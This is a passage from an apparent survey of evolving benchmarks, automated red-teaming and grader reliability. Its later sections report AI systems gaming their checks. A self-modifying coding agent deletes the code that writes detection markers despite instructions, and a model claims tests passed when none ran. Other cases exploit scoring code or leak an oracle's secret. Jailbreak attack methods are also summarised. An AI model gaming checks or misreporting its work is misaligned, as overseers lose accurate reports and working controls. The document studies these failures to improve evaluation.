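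These averages mix strong and weak models, though, and the ranking looks less reliable. GPT-5.5 matched the panel on the originals, but its score fell about eight points less on the evolved problems. It may be a better model, which near-perfect scores on the originals would hide. Qwen-3.7-Max came last on the originals but second on the evolved problems, ahead of both panel models. Selection could explain part of that reversal, because the researchers chose originals that the panel solved and evolved problems that the panel failed.

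For the published benchmark, LiveCodeBench-Plus, the researchers added another selection step, keeping only problems that the eight models together solved between 5% and 75% of the time. The benchmark contains 64 evolved problems and 27 difficult originals. Because the selection depended on the results of all eight models, only a model from outside that group can get a score free of this bias.

### CUA-SEE changes tasks and verifiers together

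CUA-SEE, the system for testing desktop agents that Wang, Tong and colleagues described in November 2026, avoids the most direct form of the bias. It doesn't try out new tasks and keep the ones that agents fail. It uses earlier runs to plan harder tasks, checks their design, and only then tests agents on them. It started with 100 tasks from OSWorld, an existing benchmark, in eight programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. Each round works as follows:

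1. A cohort of three agents attempts the current tasks. The system compares their runs to see which tasks are easy for all of them, which are hard for all, and which give unreliable results. One agent's odd mistake should not determine how a task changes.
2. A coverage registry lists the software operations that tasks have required so far. Each new task must be more demanding or add something to the registry, and the whole batch must do both.
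3. The generator writes a new version of each task that keeps its central demand. It rejects tasks that need more than 85% of the 50-step limit or whose result can't be checked.
4. The system updates the verifier by keeping, changing, removing or adding individual checks. A separate agent, working without access to the verifier, produces a correctly finished result. The verifier must accept this result and reject the starting state.

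The averages below cover five agents. A task counts as completed only if the agent passes every check, but the score includes partial credit in rounds 1 to 4.

| Round | Average score | Tasks completed | Distinct operations covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (OSWorld) | 77.6 | 77.6% | 127 |
| 1 | 60.6 | 35.8% | 235 |
| 2 | 59.7 | 31.8% | 311 |
| 3 | 54.0 | 23.0% | 391 |
| 4 | 47.5 | 16.4% | 464 |

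Wang and colleagues emphasise the fall from 60.6 in round 1 to 47.5 in round 4. The earlier fall, from 77.6 in round 0 to 60.6 in round 1, reflects both harder tasks and a change of grader. Round 0 used OSWorld's own graders, while later rounds used the new verifiers, which agreed with people on 84% of the runs checked.

The number of operations grew 3.65-fold from round 0 to round 4. A suite of 100 tasks can cover 464 operations only if the average task needs more than four, so part of this growth probably comes from tasks that each involve more operations. This makes a failure harder to trace to one operation. Longer tasks also bring agents closer to the step limit. Average run length rose from 27.4 steps in round 1 to 39.3 in round 4, where Qwen-3.7-Plus used 47.1 of its 50 steps on average. Some of its failures may be due more to the limit than to a lack of ability.

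Two of the five agents, Qwen-3.7-Plus and GPT-5.5, had no part in planning the tasks. From round 0 to round 4, they lost about 25 points on average, compared with 33 for the cohort. Most of that difference came in the first round, when the grader changed and the cohort had more points to lose because it started about 12 points higher. From round 1 to round 4, the cohort lost 13.4 points and the other two lost 12.7. These figures suggest that the later tasks are harder in general, though they include only two outside agents.

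CUA-SEE also runs a separate search for the limit of one agent. It rates each task from 0 to 5 on seven demands, such as precision or the number of items to handle consistently. Suppose an agent formats three paragraphs correctly (level 2) but fails with eight (level 4). The next probe might require five (level 3) and keep other demands low, so the cause of a failure is clear. If a run is ambiguous, the system simplifies or repeats the test. Across 1,000 such tasks for three agents, Gemini-3.5-Flash handled precise values well but struggled with large numbers of items. These probes are useful for diagnosis, but comparing agents requires a shared set of tasks.

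### ArenaBencher's panel of models

*ArenaBencher* (Liu, Dineen et al., 2025) aims to avoid tailoring tests to one model by using several. For each benchmark question, GPT-4o describes the ability being tested and writes five variants, and a judging step checks the answers. Three models, drawn from a pool of six, then attempt each variant. The three variants that give them the most trouble become examples for GPT-4o's next attempt. After three rounds, the hardest variant replaces the original question.

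On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the six models' average accuracy fell from 71.2% to 37.9% when three of them selected each question, and to 46.8% when only one did. Liu, Dineen and colleagues conclude that feedback from several models reveals more widely shared weaknesses. However, each model helps choose about half of the questions when there are three selectors, but only a sixth when there is one. The larger fall could therefore partly be selection bias, and the researchers tested no models from outside the pool.

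They also claim that the updated benchmarks separate models better and spread failures more fairly. They define separability as the average distance between the models' accuracies and their mean, in percentage points, and fairness as 100 minus that distance, so no benchmark can improve on both. In the main version, the tests became harder, but separability fell on all three benchmarks they updated, including from 15.2 to 12.2 on GSM8K.

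Three people with mathematical expertise checked 100 updated GSM8K questions and judged 96 of them correct and solvable. One invalid question asks for a comparison of speed and distance but doesn't give the time, without which the comparison can't be made.

### TRACE writes the question last

*Towards Self-Evolving Agent Benchmarks* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies TRACE to agent tasks. Like BenchEvolver, TRACE builds the solution before the question. One agent proposes ways to make a task harder. A second carries out a proposal using real tools, such as web search and code, records every step, and writes a question whose answer is in the record. A third repeats the steps to check the result. Another model then tries the question without seeing the record, and TRACE rejects the question if that model solves it reliably.

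On GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants, four models from 2025 averaged 35.5% on the original tasks, 21.3% after one round of evolution and 16.7% after two. None of the four helped generate or filter the tasks, so the direct selection bias doesn't affect this drop. However, the evolved sets are small. The reported percentages are consistent with 73 tasks in the first round and 69 in the second, compared with 165 originals. On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-5-Mini's score rose from 19.2% to 37.5% after two rounds, but that level appears to have had only eight evolved tasks.

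TRACE can also change what a question tests, as when it turned a lookup into an optimisation problem. The original question asks for the volume of a fish bag in a University of Leicester paper about feeding a dragon. The evolved version asks how much fish would fit in the best possible set of cylinders made from five square metres of metal sheet, with a weight limit for each cylinder. Guo and colleagues welcome such changes because they add variety, but a lower score on the new question is weak evidence about an agent's ability to look things up.

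TRACE's filter relies on one model, so it may not work against a better one. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) examined legal multiple-choice questions that models can answer from the options alone. The researchers filtered a set of questions until one model could no longer do this, but GPT-5.6 still answered 51.5% of them correctly from the options alone.

### An archive of successes and failures

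*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) keeps an archive from which any stored task can inspire a new one, unlike the systems described so far. Each entry is a family of related tasks with instructions and a scoring method. In each step, the generator is given a random sample of the archive and proposes a new family, adjusting the difficulty to how easily the target solves it. The generator then compares the proposal with its nearest neighbours in the archive and judges whether it is interestingly new. The archive keeps both the families that the target solves and those it fails.

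With GPT-4o as both generator and target, 5,000 steps produced 1,330 new families, which a program grouped into 25 clusters. About 20% of proposals still counted as new at the end of the run. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 generated tasks for GPT-4o, it produced 2,873 families in 46 clusters, many of them more abstract or unusual. The abilities identified in the target therefore depend partly on which model generates the tasks.

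Because the archive doesn't select only for failure, it is less prone to selection bias, but it can still contain grading errors and invalid challenges. People judged 92.2% of the tasks valid, but they agreed with the automatic scores less often on the tasks they found very difficult, which is a concern for any search that makes tasks harder.

One of the failures that Lu and colleagues feature also looks doubtful. GPT-4o had to reverse the word order of a sentence about a fox and a dog, capitalise each word, and then replace "dog" with "cat". Its answer still contained "Dog". But capitalising had already changed "dog" to "Dog", so a program that followed the steps literally would find nothing to replace. On that reading, the answer is correct and the challenge is ambiguous.

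### Which parts of quality-diversity search they use

| System | Archive | Descriptor cells | Inheritance from accepted challenges | Transfer across kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BenchEvolver | A list of accepted problems | No, but repeated ideas must add more difficulty | Yes, from the latest accepted problem | No, each lineage stays separate |
| CUA-SEE | Task lineages and a coverage registry | Yes, for tracking coverage | Yes, from round to round | Limited, because each task keeps its central demand |
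| ArenaBencher | No, only the best variants of each question | No | Yes, as examples for the next attempt | No |
| TRACE | A set of accepted tasks | No | Yes, over successive rounds | A task can change kind, but without a chosen destination |
| Automated Capability Discovery | Yes | No, the clusters come afterwards | Loose, through random examples | Possible, because the examples can be of any kind |

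CUA-SEE's registry comes closest to a MAP-Elites grid, but it records only which cells the tasks have covered and keeps no elites. These studies show that altering accepted tasks can make a benchmark harder, but they don't test whether a grid of elites would do it better. BenchEvolver, for example, stops extending a lineage after four consecutive attempts fail to produce an accepted problem. With a MAP-Elites archive, it could instead use an accepted problem from another lineage as the parent.

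## Audits of graders: how many reported failures are real

Researchers have had people or a different model rejudge the results of a few archives and evolved benchmarks. Some arithmetic helps in interpreting these audits, because a grader that is nearly always right can still fill an archive with false failures.

### How a 1% error rate fills an archive

As in an earlier example, suppose a grader raises a false alarm for 1% of the responses that the target handles well. Assume that these errors are independent of one another and that the grader never misses a real failure. If the target handles everything well and a search spreads 2,000 candidates evenly over 100 cells, each cell gets 20 candidates. The chance that a given cell meets at least one false alarm is

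1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

With 20,000 candidates, each cell gets 200, and the chance of at least one grading error in a cell rises to 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The grader's accuracy is unchanged, but a longer search gives it more chances to err, and the archive keeps the errors.

Errors also matter more when the target improves, as the earlier example with a 2% false-alarm rate showed. In general, if a share p of the challenges cause real failures and the false-alarm rate is α, then

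false share of recorded failures = α(1 − p) / [α(1 − p) + p]

With α at 1%, 1,000 challenges give these results:

| Challenges that cause real failures | Real failures recorded | False alarms | False share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 1% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10 | 91% |

A developer may respond to the shortage of real failures by searching longer, which finds more. At a real failure rate of 0.1%, about 2% of cells have had at least one real failure after 20 candidates per cell, and 18% after 200. But by then 87% of cells have also had at least one false alarm, so someone has to sort the real failures from the false ones.

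A false-alarm rate of 1% is optimistic for some graders. *ATTCK-R* (2026) reports that a judging model wrongly flagged 15 of 157 harmless responses, or 9.6%. At that rate, 87% of cells would have at least one false alarm after 20 candidates each.

The grader's errors are also unlikely to be independent. Altered challenges can inherit whatever misled the grader, so false alarms may multiply faster than the formula predicts. There may be fewer false alarms than predicted if no challenge ever triggers the error.

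Graders also miss real failures. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that small changes, such as to the style of a response, could make a judging model miss up to 24 percentage points more of the harmful responses in the same dataset. Deliberately manipulating the responses made some judges miss every harmful one. If a grader misses half of the real failures, the false share in the first row of the table rises from 8% to 15%. Changes in style can also distort comparisons over time, since a new version of a model could seem safer only because it writes differently.

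### Checks on Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan and colleagues used two models to grade responses in their cybersecurity experiment. Llama 2-chat 70B analysed each response, and CodeLlama 34B decided whether it was malicious. Experts then judged one archive of 100 prompts for each of four targets.

| Target | Successes by the automatic test | Successes by experts | Target also part of the grader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
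| Llama 2-chat 7B | 100% | 94% | No |
| CodeLlama 7B | 100% | 92% | No |
| Llama 2-chat 70B | 100% | 80% | Yes |
| CodeLlama 34B | 100% | 80% | Yes |

The automatic result of 100% is weak evidence, because the same kind of test guided the search. The experts rejected the most prompts for the two larger targets, as expected from the arithmetic if those models were harder to attack. But those two models also did the grading, and they may have been especially poor at grading their own responses. Four archives are too few to distinguish these explanations.

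In another experiment, the search generated 1,000 prompts for 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench, a fixed benchmark. A prompt counted as a success if a classifier flagged any of four responses to it. JailbreakBench's own classifier found 8 successes and Llama Guard found 66, so the two disagreed on at least 58 prompts. They could still have agreed on as many as 94% of the 1,000, because both flagged few prompts and a high agreement rate is easy to reach when failures are rare.

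Sampling four responses per prompt also gives a classifier four chances to err. A false-alarm rate of 1% per response would produce about 39 false successes in 1,000 prompts, more than half the number Llama Guard found. Nobody measured the actual rate in this experiment. The ranking of attack methods is more convincing than either success rate, because both classifiers placed Rainbow Teaming above PAIR, a rival method that used the same generator. From 2,000 prompts, PAIR had 1 success by JailbreakBench's classifier and 14 by Llama Guard.

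The choice of grader also mattered more when the target was harder to attack. Samvelyan and colleagues attacked Llama 2-chat 7B with three different system prompts:

| System prompt | Successes by GPT-4 | Successes by Llama Guard | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92% | 95% | 3 |
| Stresses helpfulness | 82% | 93% | 11 |
| Stresses safety | 51% | 74% | 23 |

Either more false alarms from Llama Guard or more missed failures from GPT-4 would produce this pattern. Two graders' rates also can't differ much when both are close to 100%.

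To compare the graders with people, four of the researchers labelled 100 responses without knowing what success rate to expect. The responses came from archives for two sizes of Llama 2, some with the safety prompt and some with none. Pairs of researchers agreed on 83% of the responses on average. GPT-4's labels matched the researchers' labels 81% of the time, and Llama Guard's matched 78% of the time. The researchers labelled 70% of the responses harmful, compared with 66% for GPT-4 and 77% for Llama Guard.

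Two people who each labelled 70% of the responses harmful at random would agree 58% of the time, so 83% is only moderate agreement. For about one response in six, two informed people disagreed on whether the model had failed. GPT-4's total was still close to the human total, which suggests that its errors in the two directions largely cancelled out. Its main result, a 92% success rate against Llama 2-chat 7B, is therefore unlikely to be greatly exaggerated. Annotators from outside the research team would have made the check stronger.

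### Judges under optimised attack

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a much larger audit with a much worse result. The researchers used five methods to try to get four open models to comply with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. One method repeated the request, and another, best-of-N, tried up to 10,000 versions with random changes to the characters. People then labelled 6,642 responses that StrongREJECT, a judging model, had flagged as harmful. The labellers counted a response as harmful if the model at least partly complied, even if its instructions would not have worked.

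People confirmed 1,437 of the 6,642 responses as harmful, or 22%. The paper gives 78% for this count and 22% for the 5,205 harmless responses. But it also states that the number of responses falls from the harmless end of the rating scale to the harmful end, which fits the counts and not the printed percentages.

The 22% depends on the mix of attacks and isn't a general error rate. Best-of-N in particular exposes the judge to so many responses that some harmless ones will get through. In one comparison, it had the highest attack success rate as judged by the model. The researchers then multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people had confirmed:

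corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision

Best-of-N now had the lowest rate of the methods compared. Grader error can therefore reverse a ranking as well as inflate a rate, at least when one method samples far more than the others.

The researchers tested four other judges, including Llama Guard 3, on 2,746 of the labelled responses, half of them harmful. The judges' average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures), compared with 50% for guessing. Changing the threshold for "harmful" wouldn't have helped much. When Llama 3.1 8B was the target, a judge called JailJudge had a 48% to 64% chance, depending on the attack, of scoring a random harmful response above a random harmless one.

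These judges do better than chance in ordinary use. Their near-chance result comes from a test that left out responses StrongREJECT had recognised as safe, such as plain refusals, and kept harmless ones that had already misled one judge. The recorded failures in an archive are selected the same way, because the search's own grader has already counted each one as a failure. The result is therefore a reasonable warning for anyone who plans to clean up an archive with a second judge, though it comes from unusual attacks on fairly small models, and newer judges may do better.

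Human labellers did not rate the flagged responses as more harmful when an attack ran for longer. Longer attacks might still have made harmful responses more common, but this design can't show whether they did, because people labelled only responses the first judge had flagged.

### The last recorded failure

When Wallace and colleagues replayed human-written attacks against GPT-5.6, the grader recorded only one successful attack, the misgraded one mentioned earlier. The test's only recorded failure was therefore false, which is the extreme case of the arithmetic above. One case doesn't establish an error rate, but it shows how little a raw count of failures means when the target resists nearly every attack.

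Inspecting recorded successes can only lower the count, since it doesn't find successful attacks that the grader failed to record. Wallace and colleagues warn that wrong labels, ambiguity and reward errors affect all their evaluations and can keep any model from a perfect score. GPT-Red's own attacks worked less than 4% of the time in the competition scenarios, and some of those successes may be errors too. The researchers judged their automatic checks for invalid attacks highly effective based on a qualitative review rather than a measured error rate.

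### Invalid coding problems

For coding problems, the main danger is an invalid challenge. *BenchEvolver* reports how many accepted problems were valid for three versions of the method, all with GPT-5.4-mini as the generator:

| Version | Valid problems |
| --- | --- |
| Statement written first | 79.3% |
| Solution first, no memory | 86.2% |
| Full method | 97.7% |

The judge was Claude Opus 4.7 working as a coding agent, not a person. With other generators, the full method scored between 89.9% and 96.7% on contest problems and between 88.9% and 98.2% on scientific programming tasks. The six expert programmers who reviewed evolved and original contest problems rated the evolved statements slightly clearer (4.83 against 4.45 out of 5), but the paper doesn't report a validity rate from them.

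A suite's validity rate understates how many of a model's failures come from invalid problems. Suppose a model fails half of the problems in a suite, including all the invalid ones. Invalid problems then account for about 5% of its failures if they make up 2.3% of the suite, and 41% if they make up 20.7%. If a better model fails only a tenth of the problems, again including all the invalid ones, the 2.3% account for nearly a quarter of its failures.

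BenchEvolver uses a slow solver to check each reference solution, but the solver can't finish the largest test cases, so the system doesn't check those. Scientific tasks have no slow solver. Instead, a model gets three attempts to solve the task from the statement, and the task passes if the best attempt satisfies at least half of the tests. This check can detect a missing instruction, but the researchers acknowledge that a model may share the reference solution's mistakes.

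The validity figures compare different ways of writing problems, not the same problems with and without checks, so they don't show how much the checks help. People reviewed the problems again for the published benchmark, LiveCodeBench-Plus, which kept 64 of 90 evolved problems. That selection also removed problems that were too easy or too hard, so the 26 rejections don't give an error rate.

### Verifiers compared with people

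For CUA-SEE, Wang and colleagues compared verifiers with human judgement on 400 desktop runs by one agent, Kimi-K2.6. The verifiers and people agreed on 84.0% of the runs, which leaves 64 disagreements. Cohen's kappa was 0.64, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The disagreements mostly arose because the system couldn't read all of a program's state, or because a verifier didn't check every requirement or checked the wrong field.

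Agreement between the verifiers and people rose from 81% to 89% over the rounds, which Wang and colleagues use as evidence that the verifiers did not get worse as the tasks changed. Much of the rise is probably due to chance, because agreement is easier when most runs fail, and Kimi completed 41% of the tasks in round 1 but 19% in round 4. If people passed about as many runs as the verifiers did, chance alone would give 52% agreement in round 1 and 69% in round 4. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would then have risen only from about 0.61 to 0.64. The verifiers seem to have stayed as accurate on harder tasks, but they probably didn't improve much.

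An agreement rate also combines errors with opposite effects. A verifier that wrongly fails a run adds a false failure to the suite, while one that doesn't check a requirement can let a real failure pass. In a separate set of 962 diagnostic tasks, the verifiers covered 92.5% of the individual requirements, so false passes remain possible even when every existing check works correctly.

### Testing the elites again

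Some false failures happen by chance, and repeating the test can expose them. Researchers who evolve robot controllers have studied how best to do this.

Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, compared search methods on four simulated tasks: a robot arm and robots with two, four and six legs. The results of a test varied at random, for example because a robot started in a slightly different position. To find out how good each finished archive really was, they tested every elite 512 more times, took the median results, and moved the elites to their correct cells. They measured the exaggeration in the original archive as

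QD-score loss = (recorded QD-score − corrected QD-score) / recorded QD-score

If an archive's recorded score is 80 and its corrected score is 60, the loss is 25%.

Ordinary MAP-Elites had the largest loss of all the methods. On three of the four tasks, its results were more exaggerated than those of a search that filled the same grid with random solutions. MAP-Elites repeatedly alters its elites, so it tests many similar solutions until one gets a lucky result. On the two-legged robot, the random search had the better archive after correction. Building on earlier elites can therefore lose its advantage when those elites were kept because of lucky results.

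Testing every new candidate several times before it could enter the archive did no better than ordinary MAP-Elites on the four- and six-legged robots. With a budget of 1,024 tests per generation, testing each candidate eight times leaves room for only 128 candidates. The method also rejects solutions that work only some of the time, although an unsteady early gait may lead to a reliable one.

Two other approaches worked better:

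- *Archive-sampling* admits a candidate after one test, but tests every elite again in each generation and updates its average score. Each cell also keeps a few reserves, so a solution can take over when a lucky elite loses its place. A variant gives new candidates extra tests as well. These two methods did best on the four-legged robot, the hardest task.
- *Deep-Grid* keeps many solutions in each cell and lets new ones replace any of them, whatever their scores. Solutions that work reliably gradually fill the cell with their offspring. It did best on the other three tasks.

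Archive-sampling needs a budget larger than the archive because it retests every stored solution in each generation. This takes little compute for an archive of 100 prompts but a lot for one of 10,000. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) breaks existing methods for noisy problems into interchangeable parts and recommends one combination, Extract-ME, as a first choice for a new problem.

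These experiments didn't involve language models, but the advice about luck should apply to them too. If a grader's false alarms are random and occur 1% of the time, repeating the test once would clear 99% of them. A test suite should still average the results instead of requiring a second failure, because that requirement would usually discard a prompt that draws a dangerous response one time in ten.

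Repetition doesn't help with consistent errors, such as the rejection of "Rhein" or a wrong answer key. It could even make such cases look stronger, because their scores are perfectly reproducible.

### Adding a second grader

A second grader can catch even the first grader's consistent errors if its own errors are unrelated to them and it is not used in the search. If it is used in the search, the generator will find challenges that both graders grade incorrectly.

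The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were far from this ideal. When all the other judges were wrong about a response, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%, much worse than a coin toss. On some requests, the judges were almost unanimous but consistently wrong. Their averaged scores did not clearly match human ratings either.

The audit's figures allow a rough estimate of what adding a second judge of the same quality would achieve. If 22% of flagged responses are truly harmful, and the second judge is right 57% of the time on both harmful and harmless responses, keeping only those it also flags would raise the harmful share to about 27%. This filter would also discard 43% of the real failures.

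The researchers found two measures that helped more. The first is to collect several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at one. If 22% of flagged responses are real failures and the errors are independent, five flagged responses include at least one real failure 71% of the time, and ten do so 92% of the time. This gives better evidence that the target can fail, but it doesn't show which responses are real failures. To benefit, an archive with a single elite per cell would also have to keep more prompts.

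The second is to drop requests that judges handle badly. Keeping the 41 most reliably judged of the 100 requests raised average accuracy to 70%. The researchers chose these requests using the same human labels, so the gain may be smaller on new data. Dropping requests also narrows the test, because failures that are hard to judge, such as subtle propaganda, would tend to disappear from it.

### How many responses people need to read

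Human review is the best available check on a grader, and an archive makes it easier to organise. With 100 elites, people can read them all, as the experts did in the cybersecurity experiment. In a larger archive, they can read a random sample from each cell. This is safer than sampling the archive as a whole, because an overall sample could easily miss a small cell full of grader exploits, and judges' accuracy varies a good deal between kinds of request.

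If half of a cell's recorded failures are false, a random sample of three will include at least one false failure seven times in eight. To estimate the share of real failures in the whole archive, reviewers should weight each cell's result by the number of prompts in the cell. Suppose one cell has 900 prompts, of which 90% are real failures, and another has 100, of which 20% are. The true share is 83%, but a reviewer who reads ten prompts from each cell and pools the results would get 55% on average.

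Even if reviewers read 30 recorded failures and confirm every one, nearly 10% of the failures in the archive could still be false. Samvelyan and colleagues' annotators often disagreed, so two people should read each response, and the suite needs a written rule for settling disagreements. Reviewers should repeat the audit for each new target model, because a grader's precision drops as real failures become rarer.

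Reviewers should also read some responses that the grader passed, to find the failures it missed. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the researchers skipped these responses because most were plain refusals and would have used up the labelling budget. Filtering out the obvious refusals with a program and randomly sampling the rest would require less labelling.

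## Reported cases of search exploiting its scorer

Researchers have described several cases in enough detail to show how a search comes to exploit a grader's errors, which the grader's error rate alone does not show.

### Images that fooled a classifier

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used MAP-Elites to search for images that a classifier would label with high confidence. Their main classifier, a version of the AlexNet network, was trained on 1.3 million photographs to sort images into 1,000 classes. The archive had one cell per class, and an image's score for a cell was the classifier's confidence that it belonged to that class. At each step, the program altered a random stored image, ran the classifier on the result, and stored it in every cell where it scored higher than the current image.

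At first, the program altered individual pixels. After 20,000 generations, it had produced images that looked like television static, but the classifier's confidence reached at least 99% in 45 classes. The median confidence across all classes was 21.6%. The researchers then used small evolving networks to generate the images, which produced regular patterns and shapes. After 5,000 generations, the median was 88.1%, about the same as for real photographs, yet people could not recognise many of the images.

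The researchers had hoped for recognisable pictures. The drawing method could produce them, since visitors to Picbreeder had used it to breed such pictures. But the search only had to produce the features that set one class apart from the others. Its "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and its "starfish" combined orange with the blue of water.

If the classifier is the system being tested, these images are real failures, because anyone can see that it is wrong to label static as a lion with near certainty. The classifier could not answer "none of these", but it could have spread its confidence over many classes. If the classifier is instead grading a search for pictures of lions, the same image is a grader exploit.

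The researchers' companion paper, *Innovation Engines* (2015), presented the combination of evolution and a trained network as automated creativity. Some of the images, including a bagel and a strawberry, resembled their class once a viewer knew the label. A selective art competition at the University of Wyoming accepted and displayed the images the researchers submitted. This supports the claim that the search can make interesting pictures, but it doesn't show that the classifier's labels were right, because the images were judged as art.

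In the same experiments, Nguyen and colleagues showed images evolved for one network to a second grader, a network with a different design. It gave the same label to only about a fifth of them. But when the search used the average confidence of three networks as its score, it still found images with an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes. Each network must have been at least 70% confident in those images. A second grader kept out of the search therefore rejected most of the exploits, but adding graders to the search did not prevent new ones.

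Retraining had mixed results. The researchers added the fooling images to the training data as a separate class and searched again. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, 15 rounds made no difference. For the photograph classifier, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained classifier also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images in the new class, so it had partly learned to spot the drawing method. A search that makes images in a different way would test the improvement more strictly.

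### A problem-writer rewarded for clutter

A generator can earn reward for bad challenges even when the grader makes no mistakes. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a solver to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. For each theorem the solver had not yet proved, a second model wrote an easier, related problem for practice. The solver attempted each problem eight times.

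The problem-writer's basic reward was the share of attempts that failed, but it got nothing if every attempt failed or if the problem was among the easiest 30% in its batch. This resembles POET's minimal criterion, and many self-play systems reward their problem-writers similarly.

In a long run with this reward alone, the problem-writer began writing statements whose long conclusions had many parts joined by "or". These eventually appeared in more than 80% of its problems, compared with less than 10% of the original theorems, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Proving any one part proves the whole statement, so the extra parts may have kept a problem solvable while making the proof harder to find. The solver had more solvable problems to practise on, but it proved fewer of the original theorems than it did with the remedy described below.

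These problems were solvable and Lean checked the proofs correctly, so they don't fit the earlier categories of false failure. Failing one would be a real failure, but it would mostly show that the solver handles cluttered statements poorly. A test suite could fill up with such problems even if its verifier were perfect.

The remedy was a third model, called the Guide, which scores how closely each problem relates to its unsolved theorem and how cleanly it is written:

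reward = (reward from the solve rate) × (Guide's score)

If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, the first factor is 0.75. Multiplying it by a Guide score of 0.9 gives a reward of about 0.68, while a score of 0.1 gives about 0.08. Clutter therefore no longer produces a high reward, much as GPT-Red's validity checks prevent an invalid attack from receiving one.

With the Guide, the problems kept roughly the length and form of the original theorems. That is weak evidence of quality, because Bailey and colleagues wrote the Guide's instructions after noting flaws in problems from a test run. The solver's progress is a better measure. Bailey and colleagues estimate that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the theorems with the Guide and 65.5% without it. The gain is small given that the estimates can shift by about 1.1 points depending on which data they include, but the version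 with the Guide was ahead throughout the run.

Basing each problem on an unsolved theorem mattered more. When the researchers removed both this link and the Guide, the solver did no better than with ordinary training on the theorems alone. They also tried a problem-writer that never learned, so it could not adapt to its reward or exploit it. The solver soon mastered the problems this writer could produce, and made less progress than with the one whose problems had become cluttered.

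The Guide doesn't learn either. Bailey and colleagues expect harder theorems to require a Guide that learns, because the kinds of problems that help the solver will change.

### An agent that removed the evidence

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code. The program picks an agent from the archive, has it modify itself, tests the new version, and adds that version if it can still edit code.

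In one experiment, researchers tried to stop the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from writing out imaginary tool calls, which it sometimes did when its input was very long. For example, it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none. The researchers' code put special markers in the log whenever an agent really used a tool, so markers in the model's own text showed that it had imitated a tool call. The score ranged from 0 to 2, based on three coding tasks.

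Agent 96 reached 1.67 by detecting imaginary tool calls and removing them from the text. Agent 114 got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, one of which removed the code that wrote the markers, even though its instructions prohibited changing them. The score was a false pass because the detector found nothing while the model still produced imaginary tool calls.

The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents. They say such exploits were more frequent when the functions were visible, but give no counts. Hiding the functions did not protect the markers, because the code that wrote them was part of the agent.

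### Flaws in the checking code

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, evolves programs that search for mathematical objects such as dense packings of spheres. The user supplies the scoring code. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that, on 67 problems, AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 and matched it for 36. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, who ran these experiments, describe a "cheating phenomenon" in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025).

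Their very first problem was to find a function f that makes this ratio as large as possible:

score = [smallest value of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx for t from 0 to 1] / [∫ |f(x)| dx]²

Mathematicians had already proved that the ratio can't exceed 0.411. The scoring program estimated the integrals numerically, which usually means evaluating a function at a limited number of points. A function that equals 1 at those points and 0 nearly everywhere else has almost no area, but its estimated area would be the same as if it equaled 1 everywhere. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the estimate and got an impossibly high score. Georgiev and colleagues would now allow only step functions with fixed step sizes, which had worked well on similar problems.

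The researchers made the scorer deliberately strict for another problem, which was to find the largest solid that can move around two corners of a corridor. The scorer counted only small cells that stayed inside the corridor for the whole journey. This gave a guaranteed volume of 1.81, slightly below their estimate of 1.84.

In another case, AlphaEvolve evolved programs to identify a hidden function in a guessing game. A program earned 1,000 points for a correct guess, but lost 1 point for each value of the function it looked up and 10 for each question it asked an "oracle" that knew the function. Each program had to play about a hundred games, so the researchers used a very cheap language model as the oracle. They told it never to reveal the function, but certain questions sometimes got it to do so by accident. For example, it once replied that it was easy to tell whether 1/(x+6) was periodic,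 which gave the function away. The best programs then specialised in getting the oracle to reveal the function quickly.

The researchers fixed this by allowing only "yes" or "no" and treating any other reply as "yes". The oracle still often gave wrong answers. If the oracle had been the model under test, each leak would have been a real failure, like giving away the password in Dharna, Lu and Clune's experiment.

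Outsiders sometimes find an exploit after publication. The Japanese company Sakana AI used evolution and language models to write kernels (small programs for graphics processors) and reported that some ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the scoring code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana AI confirmed the flaw in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, apologised, and strengthened the scoring code.

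### Older cases and what they can prove

Evolutionary search exploited scorers long before it used language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers. One concerns GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolution. In one experiment, GenProg scored each candidate program by comparing the program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others. The researchers noticed the sudden appearance of many perfect scores, inspected the programs, and found that they were still broken.

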